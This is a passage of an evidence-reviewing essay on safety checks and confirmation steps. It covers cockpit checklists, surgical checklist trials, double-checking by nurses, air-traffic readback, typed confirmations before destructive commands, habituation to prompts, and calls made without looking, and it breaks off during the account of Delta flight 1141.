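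The cockpit voice recording was useful evidence because Northwest required both pilots to say the flap setting aloud. Their silence suggested that they had not made the check, and the position of the flap handle and the damage to the wing supported this. Without such a rule, investigators could have inferred very little from the silence, since the pilots might have looked without speaking. Correct calls are harder to interpret, as when the crew of Delta flight 1141 gave the correct flap calls and then took off without flaps.

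In *Cockpit Checklists*, a later version of their study, Degani and Wiener recommend placing the most critical items at the start of a list, before an interruption is likely, and repeating the few that may change during taxiing. They also want pilots to answer with the actual value instead of "set" or "checked", and to touch or point to the control. Each added item lengthens the list, though, and pilots complained of accidentally skipping items on long lists. Some older aircraft had 76 items on the list before engine start. Between engine start and takeoff, one airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items and another's had 13.

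### The evidence from aviation

US regulations require airlines to have a cockpit checklist and crews to follow it, so no airline could take part in a trial that withheld checklists from half its flights. Accidents are also so rare that such a trial would need an enormous number of flights.

To study checklists, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and searched three databases of accidents and incidents. They did not try to estimate how many errors checklists prevent. Accident reports usually described the outcome but not the kind of checklist error that had contributed, and one of the databases held only voluntary reports from pilots and others.

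Accident investigations also can't show how much skipping a checklist raises the risk of a crash. They can show that a crew skipped one before a crash, but crews also skip them on flights that end safely, and nobody writes reports about those flights, so we don't know how often it happens. The case for cockpit checklists rests mainly on how they prevent errors, which is easy to follow in accidents such as Northwest 255, and on the lack of any obvious harm from using them.

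Two simulator experiments from the early 1980s compared paper checklists with computerised ones that kept track of completed items. In both, crews made fewer errors with the computerised checklists, although in the second they worked faster on paper. The results help in choosing between types of checklist, but they don't measure the benefit of using one. At the public hearing on flight 255, more than 50 years after the Model 299 crash, Wiener testified that he knew of no human-factors research on how to design a checklist.

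### Surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgery. Teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Before the cut, the team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site, and discuss what might go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

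Reading out "antibiotics" from the surgical checklist can reveal that nobody has given them, much as reading out "flaps" in a cockpit can reveal that nobody has set them. But the surgical checklist also has team members introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which is meant to help them work together better. So better patient outcomes with the checklist would not show that the spoken checks were responsible.

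Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded deaths and major complications for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, then recorded the same outcomes for 3,955 more. The rate of death in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

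The results helped spread the checklist around the world. Hospitals in Ontario adopted one between 2008 and 2010, most shortly before the government began requiring them to report publicly how often they used it. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

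| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Source of outcomes | Trained staff following patients | Administrative health records |

The Ontario study was much larger, so chance probably doesn't explain its result. Its margin of error on deaths runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, which is consistent with a modest benefit but hard to reconcile with deaths falling by nearly half.

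One possible explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain, since about 61% of them went home the same day, compared with under 10% in the eight hospitals. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either, even though it had started about as high as in the eight hospitals.

Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist over the same period, so other changes could have affected the results of both. This matters more for the study of eight hospitals, because the researchers told each one where its care was deficient before asking it to introduce the checklist. They also visited every site, and each hospital had a local leader for the project. Some of the improvement may have come from that attention.

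Randomised trials deal with this problem better, but there are few. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2016), a review of 25 studies, includes two. One randomly assigned 700 patients in India to surgery with or without the checklist. Of those treated with the checklist, 5.7% died, compared with 10% of those treated without it. In the other trial, departments in Norway started using the checklist in random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5% over 4,475 operations.

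Results were better with the checklist in both trials, but each trial has a weakness. In India the same hospital treated both groups, so staff could have carried habits from one to the other, although this would normally make the checklist look less effective than it is. The Norwegian researchers excluded about a quarter of the operations in the checklist group, where teams had not complied with the checklist. Teams may be more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are at higher risk, so excluding these operations probably exaggerates the checklist's benefit.

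A rough calculation suggests that excluding these patients cannot explain the whole difference. If they had complications at the old rate of 19.9%, the overall rate with the checklist would still have fallen to about 13.7%. The improvement would disappear only if more than 40% of them had complications.

Later research has added less than one might hope. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) reviewed 13 studies, all of them before-and-after comparisons or non-randomised studies that followed groups of patients. New surgical trials have also become harder to run, as in aviation. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (2020) describes a test in western Norway of additional checklists for use before and after surgery. The WHO checklist was already mandatory there, so every patient was supposed to get it.

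### How fully teams carried out the list

Supporters of the checklist usually explain the Ontario result by saying that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance, but these figures come from the first half of 2013, well over a year after the last period that Urbach and colleagues compared. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed the list, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the team did the checks.

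*Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* (2015) set a higher standard. Observers in the operating room recorded whether a team attempted the checklist, and separately whether it completed every item with all members present and actively taking part. A team that mumbled through the items while the surgeon was still scrubbing would meet only the first standard, but its checklist could easily appear as completed in Ontario's figures.

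Poor execution is a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but only if the execution was very poor. Complications fell by 36% in the eight hospitals. In Ontario the best estimate is a fall of about 1%, and the most optimistic end of the margin of error is about 10%. If some Ontario teams gained as much as the eight hospitals did and the rest gained nothing, the successful teams performed about 3% of the operations on the best estimate, and at most a little more than a quarter. That seems low, given that nearly all the Ontario hospitals had run training or a special programme to introduce the list.

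The eight hospitals did not fully follow the checklist either. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time, confirming the patient's identity aloud and counting the sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7% after the hospitals adopted the checklist, so more than four in ten still missed at least one.

This increase also looks too small to account for the results. Complications fell by 4 per 100 patients overall. If the whole benefit went to the additional 22.5% of patients who received all six steps, complications in that group would have had to fall by about 18 per 100, but only 11 per 100 of all patients had a complication to begin with. Other patients may have gained one or two steps without reaching six, and patients who used to miss steps may have been at higher risk. Even so, better teamwork, the researchers'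 attention or unrelated changes probably contributed a good deal.

To see whether enthusiasm mattered, Urbach and colleagues compared hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that adopted it late, and found no real difference. They note that the only other studies with effects as large as those in the eight hospitals combined the checklist with team training or a wider set of checklists. Most likely, a surgical checklist helps when a hospital uses it to change how its teams work, and an order to use one adds much less. How fully teams carry it out probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but I doubt perfect execution in Ontario would have halved deaths.

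### Whether a second checker helps

The cockpit method relies on a second person catching what the first one misses. If two people each independently miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. In practice, both may miss the same hard-to-see errors, or each may take less care because the other is there.

Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, tested this at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, where the best-known pointing-and-calling experiment also took place. Students searched screens of Japanese characters for four target characters hidden among lookalikes and clicked each one they found. Some checked the screens once, some checked them twice, and some handed over to a second student for the second check. In half of the double checks, the marks from the first check stayed visible in red,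 and in the other half the software hid them. The analysis covered 183 students.

Every kind of double check left fewer missed characters than a single check, but the researchers counted a character as missed only if both checks had missed it, so a second check could never make the score worse. More usefully, students who knew a second check would follow did not miss significantly more characters on the first. Expecting a second check does not seem to have made them careless, at least over a session of about 15 minutes.

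In the double checks, two people missed fewer characters than one person checking twice if the first marks stayed visible. When the software hid the marks, one person checking twice did about as well as two. Students who could see their own earlier marks also spent less time on their second check than students who checked only once spent on their single check. They may have trusted their first answers, or the red marks may have drawn their eyes away from what they had missed. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

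This suggests that for people who work alone, a fresh second look may be nearly as good as a colleague's check. But the students were searching for many small targets, where a second look helps because attention wanders between them. An engineer who is sure that the left window is server two may well misread it again a minute later, while a second engineer might not share that belief.

Adding checkers may not help. Masuda and colleagues describe an earlier Japanese experiment in which three or more people checking addressed envelopes for the same errors caught fewer of them than two people did. In a bottle-sorting task where each person checked something different, more checkers caught more errors. The earlier researchers did not test their results statistically, so the drop from two checkers to three could be due to chance.

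Hospitals often require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, but *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the second nurse checked independently.

Surveys give mixed evidence on whether double-checking reduces errors. Anaesthetists in Ethiopia who did not always double-check their drugs were more likely to report errors, according to *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* (2023), but careful people may both check more and err less. In a survey of 89 Italian units, *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) found that those double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared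 with those double-checking every drug. Units with no double check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If double-checking explained these differences, the units without it should have done worst. Units that have had many errors may introduce checks because of them, and some units are probably more willing to report errors.

Simulations show more directly how double checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019) reported 29 drug errors that a double check could have stopped, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, nurses double-checked the step that was wrong but missed the error. In the other 15, the double check apparently did not cover that step. Making nurses go through every item might have helped with those 15 errors, but not with the first 14. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), staff preparing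 an opioid performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, warns that a documented double check may not have been independent, because the second nurse may simply confirm what the first has said. Spoken checks in general have this problem. A first officer who calls "flaps 11" gives the captain something to verify, but also tells the captain what to expect on the indicator. In the railway institute's experiment, seeing earlier marks did clear harm only to people checking their own work, so the risk with two people may be small. It is also easy to avoid if the second engineer reads the server's name from the screen and compares it with the work order before the first engineer says which server it is.

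## Spoken and typed confirmation before an irreversible action

Pilots and surgeons confirm details with other people, but an engineer working alone has no colleague to compare the server's name with the work order. Software can do part of this job by delaying a deletion until the engineer answers a prompt. How many errors a confirmation step catches depends largely on what the operator has to say or type.

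### Assent, names and observed facts

In the weakest form of confirmation, the operator only has to agree, for example by typing "yes" or clicking OK. In a stronger form, the operator has to name the target. The operator may also have to report a fact that he or she must look up and that would be different if the target were wrong. For the engineer deleting an old database from server two, one such fact is the number of customers connected at that moment, which should be zero on server two and might be several hundred on server one.

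The table shows which errors each form can catch, assuming the engineer types the server's name from the plan, the software compares it with the name of the connected machine, and the engineer really looks up the number of customers.

| What has gone wrong | "Yes" | Server's name | Customers connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer pressed Enter too early | Can catch it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
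| The engineer is on server one but believes it is server two | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| The work order names server one by mistake | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A colleague has moved the customers to server two | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The accounts department still needs the old database | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

An engineer on the wrong server usually has no doubts, and will sincerely answer "yes".

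Asking for the server's name works well only if the engineer has to supply it. An engineer who means to work on server two may be connected to server one by mistake. If the prompt doesn't show the name, the engineer types "server two" from the plan and the software rejects it. If the prompt shows "server one" to be copied, an accurate copy is accepted, and the engineer has to notice while typing that the name is wrong. Saying the name aloud doesn't protect an engineer working alone, who will say "server two" if they believe the window belongs to that server. A colleague who can't see the screen won't hear anything wrong either.

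Asking the operator to report an observed fact takes more effort than asking for a "yes", because somebody has to decide in advance which answers would be alarming. It also leaves a better record. An investigator can compare "customers connected: 0" in the log with the server's count for that minute, but can't check a "yes" that way.

### Readback in air traffic control

When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, such as a new altitude or radio frequency, the pilot routinely repeats it. The controller listens to this repetition, called a readback, and corrects any differences. A controller who fails to correct a wrong readback has made a hearback error.

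Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, counted pilots' wrong readbacks and controllers' failures to correct them in ten hours of recordings. Pilots wrongly read back nine (0.77%) of the 1,169 clearances and instructions that controllers gave. Eight of these errors involved a radio frequency and one an altitude. Controllers corrected seven of the nine. A 1993 study of similar traffic found nearly the same rate of wrong readbacks, 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of them. With only nine errors in the 2017 study, the true share that controllers correct could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 97%.

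The error rate also depends on what researchers count. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) analysed 51 hours of busy traffic from five US centres and found something missing or wrong in about 71% of pilots' responses. Most of these pilots had only left something out, but omissions matter because a controller cannot correct a number that the pilot has not repeated. About 4% of responses contained a wrong or transposed item. This is five times the Kansas City rate, perhaps partly because the recordings came from periods with many international flights. Pilots gave more wrong or transposed items when a message covered two or more topics, and Prinzo and colleagues recommend a maximum of three.

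Readback is good at catching misheard instructions, but it does not help if the instruction itself is wrong. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of incident reports from the Kansas City centre, in which loss of radio contact was a common problem. In 14% of those cases, controllers had given the wrong frequency, which a pilot could have repeated perfectly. Another 13% came from pilots' errors, including dialling the wrong frequency, which can also happen after a perfect readback. Similarly, an engineer can correctly repeat "empty server two" and then type the command into server one's window.

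The recording contains both the instruction and the readback, so someone else can compare them again later. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes work on software to find wrong readbacks that controllers had not corrected. These uncorrected errors are one cause of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway where it should not be. When a train driver calls out alone, the recording has no second voice to compare with the driver's.

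### A five-second pause in gallbladder surgery

When surgeons remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, they clip and cut the small duct and the artery that lead to it. The main bile duct can look like the small one, and cutting it can cause lasting harm. Surgeons injure a bile duct in 0.3% to 1.5% of these operations, and visual mix-ups account for 97% of the major injuries, according to Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*. An engineer who mistakes db1 for db2 makes much the same kind of error.

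Guidelines therefore recommend that surgeons reach a "critical view of safety" before they clip anything. This view has three criteria: the surgeon must see two tubes, and only two, entering the gallbladder, must have cleared fat and other tissue from the triangle around them, and must have separated the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver.

In December 2018 two of the researchers gave a short talk at a morning staff meeting in a Strasbourg hospital. They asked the surgeons to point out the three criteria and state them to the assistant during the five-second pause. The paper they cited for the pointing and speaking was *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes*, the Japanese experiment in which people switched between rules. The surgeons had no other training on the subject during the study.

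The researchers then compared videos of 171 operations from the year before the talk with 172 from the year after, performed by a total of 17 surgeons. Two reviewers judged each video independently, and a more experienced surgeon settled disagreements. When judging the criteria, they left out operations in which the surgeon had abandoned the standard method.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
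| All three criteria met | 25 of 157 (15.9%) | 64 of 145 (44.1%) |
| Only two tubes entering the gallbladder | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| Triangle cleared | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Lowest part separated from the liver | 26.8% | 64.1% |
| Surgeon gave up on the standard method | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Median time to first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |
| Written report names the critical view | 1.3% | 28.8% |

The surgeons took almost six minutes longer to reach the first clip, although the rule required a pause of only five seconds. More of the later patients had previously had an inflamed gallbladder, which may explain some of the extra time. The surgeons probably also dissected more carefully because they knew they would have to state the criteria, since nobody can clear a triangle of tissue in five seconds. If so, much of the benefit came before the pause. Senior residents, who did most of the operations,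 improved from 7.2% to 39.1%, and consultants from 29.3% to 50.9%.

Leaving out the abandoned operations made little difference to the result. It could have made the second year look better, because more operations were abandoned that year, but the share of all operations that met the criteria still rose from 14.6% to 37.2%.

Other weaknesses are more serious. No comparable group of surgeons worked without the rule in the second year. The talk reminded surgeons of the criteria and also asked them to pause, and either could have produced the improvement. The hospital filmed operations in both years, so the camera alone cannot explain the change, but surgeons who had heard the talk may have guessed what reviewers would look for. One of the two reviewers had also given the talk, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide which year a video came from.

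No observer in the operating room recorded whether the surgeons paused, pointed or spoke, so the study measured the effect of asking for a pause, and some surgeons may have improved without pausing. The share of operations meeting all three criteria rose to almost 70% soon after the talk, then settled at about 45% within a year. Mascagni and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have applied the rule less over time. The early peak implies that most of the surgeons already knew how to reach the critical view.

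No patient had a major bile duct injury in either year, so the study cannot show whether the rule prevents them. If surgeons injured a duct in 0.5% of operations and the rule halved that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 operations before the rule and 9,400 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Strasbourg's low starting rate was not unusual. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes another set of videos, in which surgeons met the criteria in 18% of operations on uninflamed gallbladders and 10% of those on inflamed ones. Experts had recommended a pause before clipping before the Strasbourg study, based on their own opinion. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review, now advises routine pauses at several points in the operation, including before clipping.

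The videos are also recorded demonstrations, and in the second year the rule almost tripled the share that showed all three criteria before the first clip. A model trained on the first year's videos to predict the surgeon's next action would learn mostly from examples of surgeons clipping without the full view. More than half of the second year's videos are still such examples. The reviewers judged the pictures, so the result does not depend on what anyone said. A picture of the cleared triangle is better evidence than a call that it is clear, though it does not show whether the surgeon stopped to look.

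The written reports were much less informative. In the first year, 96.7% of them recorded that the surgeon had identified the duct and the artery, which Mascagni and colleagues treat as the two-tube criterion. The reviewers saw that criterion met in only 54.1% of the videos. In the second year, the figure rose to 71.7% for the videos and 97.5% for the reports. Some surgeons may have used "identified" more loosely than the reviewers did. Even so, anyone relying on that line of the reports would have missed how often the reviewers found the criterion unmet, and how much that improved.

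### Typed names in software, and the GitLab deletion

Software companies have adopted typed confirmations mostly because they seem sensible. GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, makes users type the name of a repository (the store for a project's files) before they can delete it, and displays the name on the page. molly-guard, a small program for Linux servers, makes anyone who tries to shut down a machine over a remote connection type the machine's name, but does not display it. That suits an engineer who has several windows open and might type in the wrong one, although the command prompt just above may show the name. Some engineers also say a risky command aloud to a colleague before running it. No one seems to have published counts of how many deletions or shutdowns these practices have prevented.

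In the GitLab deletion of January 2017, the engineer mistook the machine db1 for db2. Typing "yes" would not have revealed the mistake, nor would speaking a warning to a colleague who could not see the terminal. A prompt that asked for the machine's name without displaying it would probably have stopped the deletion.

Checking the directory's size first would also have exposed the error, even if someone had mislabelled the servers. After the earlier wipe, db2's directory should have held a few stray files at most, while db1's held around 300 GB. GitLab (2017) reported in its first note on the incident that only about 4.5 GB was left when the engineer stopped the command.

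GitLab concentrated on faster recovery rather than on blocking dangerous commands. It began taking snapshots every hour instead of every 24 hours, and made it more obvious which machine an engineer is using. It argued that a safer delete command would guard against one kind of accident, but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. This seems the right priority, because a working backup makes a deletion reversible whatever caused it. But GitLab could also have required engineers to type the machine's name before deleting data, which takes a few seconds.

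### Clicking and typing in hospitals

Hospitals, unlike software companies, have run an experiment on confirmation steps. Doctors who order drugs and tests on a computer sometimes have the wrong patient's record open, which is the same slip as typing a command into the wrong window. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to one of three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions.

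One group of staff worked as usual. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. A third group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. Clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% (margin of error 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). These margins do not overlap, so typing was almost certainly better than clicking.

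To find the errors, the researchers searched for orders that someone had cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of the 223 events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders. This method finds only mistakes that staff soon notice, so it doesn't show whether typing works as well against the mistakes that nobody notices, which are the dangerous ones.

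Typing could work better than clicking because it makes people retrieve the patient's identity, or because it takes longer. In the Japanese railway institute's tests, making people wait for a second reduced errors about as much as pointing did. A dialog in five New York emergency departments combined a click with a compulsory delay of 2.5 seconds, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That reduction is roughly midway between those for clicking and typing in the randomised trial. The hospitals and study designs differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that delay accounts for some of the benefit. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35% fall with typed identification, over just eight weeks in one department.

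These prompts take a lot of time in total. In the New York study, *Intercepting wrong patient orders*, staff spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each dialog, and preventing one error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 dialogs. That is a reasonable use of time if the error could kill a patient or wipe out a company's data, but not if someone can undo it in a minute.

Hospitals have also reduced wrong-patient orders without asking for confirmation, by making patients easier to tell apart, much as GitLab planned to do for its servers by changing the command prompt. Newborns often have nearly identical temporary names, such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson. When one intensive care unit added the mother's first name, making them Wendysgirl Jackson and Brendagirl Johnson, the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, Columbia University reports. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues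 (2024) found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system when the record included the patient's photograph (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of about 2.6 million orders, also found fewer errors with photographs.

None of these three studies was randomised, and patients with photographs may differ from those without in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, the reductions are about as large as the one from typing, and staff lose no time. An engineer could get some of the same benefit by giving the two servers very different names. Unlike a typed answer, though, a clearer name or a photograph leaves no sign in the record that anyone looked at it.

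### Getting used to the prompt

People who see the same prompt repeatedly stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call habituation. This is a particular danger with confirmations because nearly all of them appear when nothing is wrong.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to counter it. In one experiment, people recruited to review online games saw what looked like a request to install Microsoft software, but for some of them the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". Some versions of the dialog delayed people when they moved to click "install", for example by making them wait while the name appeared letter by letter or retype it with pasting switched off. The researchers' preferred designs reduced the share of people who took the less safe option by up to half.

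Another experiment tested habituation. Participants went through the same dialog many times with nothing useful in one field, and then that field showed information they needed to choose correctly. People whose dialogs had kept them from proceeding immediately were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. This is encouraging for typed confirmations, but the repetitions all happened in one online session, while an engineer may see the same prompt for years.

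Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a longer study, *Tuning out security warnings*, in which students installed apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. The apps came from an app store that the researchers had secretly set up, and the students had been told to reject any app that asked for certain permissions, such as deleting their photos. They saw only about five permission warnings a day, yet they obeyed them substantially less often as the weeks went by. The decline was slower among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% benefit from such changes.

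The New York dialog lost much less of its effect. Wrong-patient orders were down by 30% at first and still down by 24.8% after two years. The dialog's compulsory delay may have helped, or doctors may recognise a wrong patient's name more easily than students recognise a risky permission. Other changes in the departments over those two years could also have kept the rate down.

Typing an observed fact can also become a habit if the right answer never changes. An engineer who has typed "0" for the number of connected customers at every previous deletion can type it again without looking. The size of the directory differs between jobs, so the engineer has to look it up, and the software can reject a wrong figure.

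## Checks that are skipped, or spoken without being made

A rule that requires calls can fail in three ways. The operator may say nothing, may make the call without checking, or may look at the target and see what they expected. The table shows what a recording would contain in each case, using the example of an engineer who is connected to server one but believes it is server two.

| | Microphone | Camera on the engineer | Eye-tracker |
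|---|---|---|---|
| No call | Silence | No pointing, though the head may turn towards the server's name | A look at the name, if the engineer checked silently |
| Empty call | A normal call | Perhaps a head turned elsewhere | No look at the name |
| Looks, but sees the expected name | A normal call | A normal check | A normal look |

A microphone alone can show only that an operator skipped a call. An eye-tracker can also show that the operator made the call without looking at the item being checked, but an operator who looks at it without taking it in produces much the same recording as one who reads it carefully.

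### Calls that nobody makes

The 70 building-site tasks that workers did without the required pointing-and-calling were all at one site in Osaka, which Hamaguchi watched from 9.30 am to 3 pm. The workers did not skip it out of ignorance, since in questionnaires at sites in Osaka and Fukushima every worker knew the method and about 70% had been trained in it. They rated their own use of it at 2.6 on a five-point scale, which seems high given that Hamaguchi never saw it used in the 70 tasks, but the rating also covers the Fukushima sites.

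Workers who skipped pointing-and-calling mostly said that the people around them didn't do it, that they were in a hurry, or that the task was short. Fewer said that it was a nuisance, embarrassing or uncool, and interviews showed the same pattern. People may be reluctant to admit to embarrassment, but the most common reasons are plausible. The first also perpetuates itself, since workers who skip the call give others a reason to skip it, and a single conscientious worker will not change much.

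Hamaguchi then tried to make pointing and calling a habit at the Osaka site. Everyone there received training, and supervisors learned to praise workers who pointed and called, and to scold those who did not, make them do it on the spot, and then praise them. Hamaguchi also visited about every two weeks to watch and coach. About six weeks after the training, workers used the method in roughly 90% of cases. About two weeks after the experiment ended, Hamaguchi watched from a pavement near the site and found that use had dropped to about 60%.

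That is still a large improvement on zero, but it comes from one site, and its cause is unclear. Two sites in Fukushima had the training without the visits, and one of them also had the praise and scolding. Questionnaires showed no significant change at any of the three sites. A second experiment, which encouraged foremen to praise their crews more generally, found no significant change either. The visits themselves may have caused much of the improvement in Osaka, which would also explain the drop once they stopped. As on the New York subway, a worker could also satisfy a supervisor by pointing without paying attention.

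Airline pilots leave out calls too, particularly ones that seem redundant. For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat. As an aircraft nears the altitude where it should level off, one pilot has to call "one thousand to go". A chime sounds at almost the same moment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the call about a third of the time, counting calls made only after the chime as missed. A late call would look normal in a transcript, but it is no longer an independent check. If someone has set the autopilot wrongly, the chime may not sound, and then nothing prompts the pilot to call.

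The more often people normally make a call, the more an investigator can infer from its absence. Silence about the flaps on Northwest 255 was evidence that the crew had not checked them, because crews normally called them aloud. Nobody made calls on the Osaka site, so silence there was no evidence that a worker had failed to look.

### Answers given without looking

Berman recorded 899 departures from the airlines' written procedures, an average of 15 per flight, including very minor ones. Of these, 194 involved checklists.

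| What the crew did | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Used a list meant for checking finished work as a do-list | 48 |
| Answered without looking | 43 |
| Left out an item, or answered it wrongly or incompletely | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the list | 13 |

In one of the 43 cases, a first officer never looked up from the card to check the switches on the overhead panel. Others answered before looking, and some gave the expected answer although the control was in the wrong position. One captain answered "on" for an air supply that was off, and may well have been looking at it.

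Dismukes and Berman stress that pilots did nearly everything correctly. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which could go wrong in several ways, so they put the error rate at "probably well under one percent" of opportunities. If each item is instead counted as one opportunity, and every flight included all 197, the 194 checklist deviations would come to about 1.6% of items. Answers given without looking would come to about 0.4% of items, or 0.7% of answers if only half of the 197 were answers. Even at 0.7%, pilots in these cockpits probably looked before making most calls.

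The true rate of empty calls could be higher. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so a pilot who faced the panel while thinking about something else would have counted as checking it. This method could also have missed some real checks, since a pilot can glance sideways without turning. Crews knew an observer was sitting behind them and probably took more care than usual.

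Crews varied widely around this average. Berman saw at most two checklist deviations on 31 of the flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews with more checklist deviations before takeoff tended to have more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. This correlation suggests that running checklists loosely is partly a habit of particular crews, though some of it may reflect how well Berman knew each type of aircraft.

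Colleagues seldom correct the habit. Crews or others caught 18% of all deviations and only 14% of those involving checklists. First officers pointed out 12% of the captain's deviations when the captain was flying, while captains pointed out 28% of the first officer's when the roles were reversed. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about those they noticed.

Lapses in checking also seldom have consequences that would correct the habit. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible consequence beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. A pilot who says "flaps 11" without looking is nearly always right, because the flaps are nearly always at 11. Each such answer saves a moment and does no visible harm, which is probably the main way people come to make calls without checking.

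Dismukes and Berman suggest another way a check can be spoken without being made. A pilot who remembers setting a switch a minute ago may answer from that memory instead of looking at the switch, but the memory may be from a previous flight, perhaps one only a few hours earlier. Airlines' manuals are often vague about whether answering from memory is acceptable.

Degani and Wiener had seen similar behaviour about two decades earlier on their 72 flights, where the crews did not know what the observers were studying. Pilots often answered the moment they heard the challenge, especially during busy approaches. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from it, so nobody was verifying anything. Some pilots read out several items together and got several answers back together. At night, a few took out the checklist card without turning on a light to read it. Others touched the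 card but left it in its slot and recited the list from memory. Degani and Wiener did not count these cases, so their study does not show how common they were.

The pilots who touched the card did so without reading it. Something similar happened in an experiment for Kajita's undergraduate thesis at Osaka University, in which participants pointed and called while comparing written characters. Kajita scored pointing, calling and looking separately, and counted a look only if the participant turned their face squarely towards the characters. Under time pressure, participants kept pointing and calling to the end, but began to leave out the look in the second half of the task. Kajita suggests that they found looking a nuisance, or dropped it deliberately to save time.

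The participants must have seen something of the characters to do the task at all, so they had probably replaced a proper look with a quick glance. This is still a problem for anyone relying on a recording, because the participants kept the two parts that a camera and microphone pick up most easily and first dropped the part that finds errors. An observer would notice a missing gesture at once, but people can shorten a look without anybody noticing.

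### The answer on Delta 1141

The clearest recorded example of a call without a proper check comes from the crash of a Delta Boeing 727 on takeoff from Dallas/Fort Worth on 31 August 1988. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The crew had shut down an engine to save fuel while waiting in a queue. They had restarted it and were running their checklists when the controller unexpectedly moved them ahead of the other aircraft, then cleared them for takeoff 30 seconds later.

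The second officer read out "flaps", and the first officer gave the correct response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", which reported two flap readings and the light for the slats. But the flaps and slats were retracted, and the alarm that should have warned the crew failed because of a faulty component.

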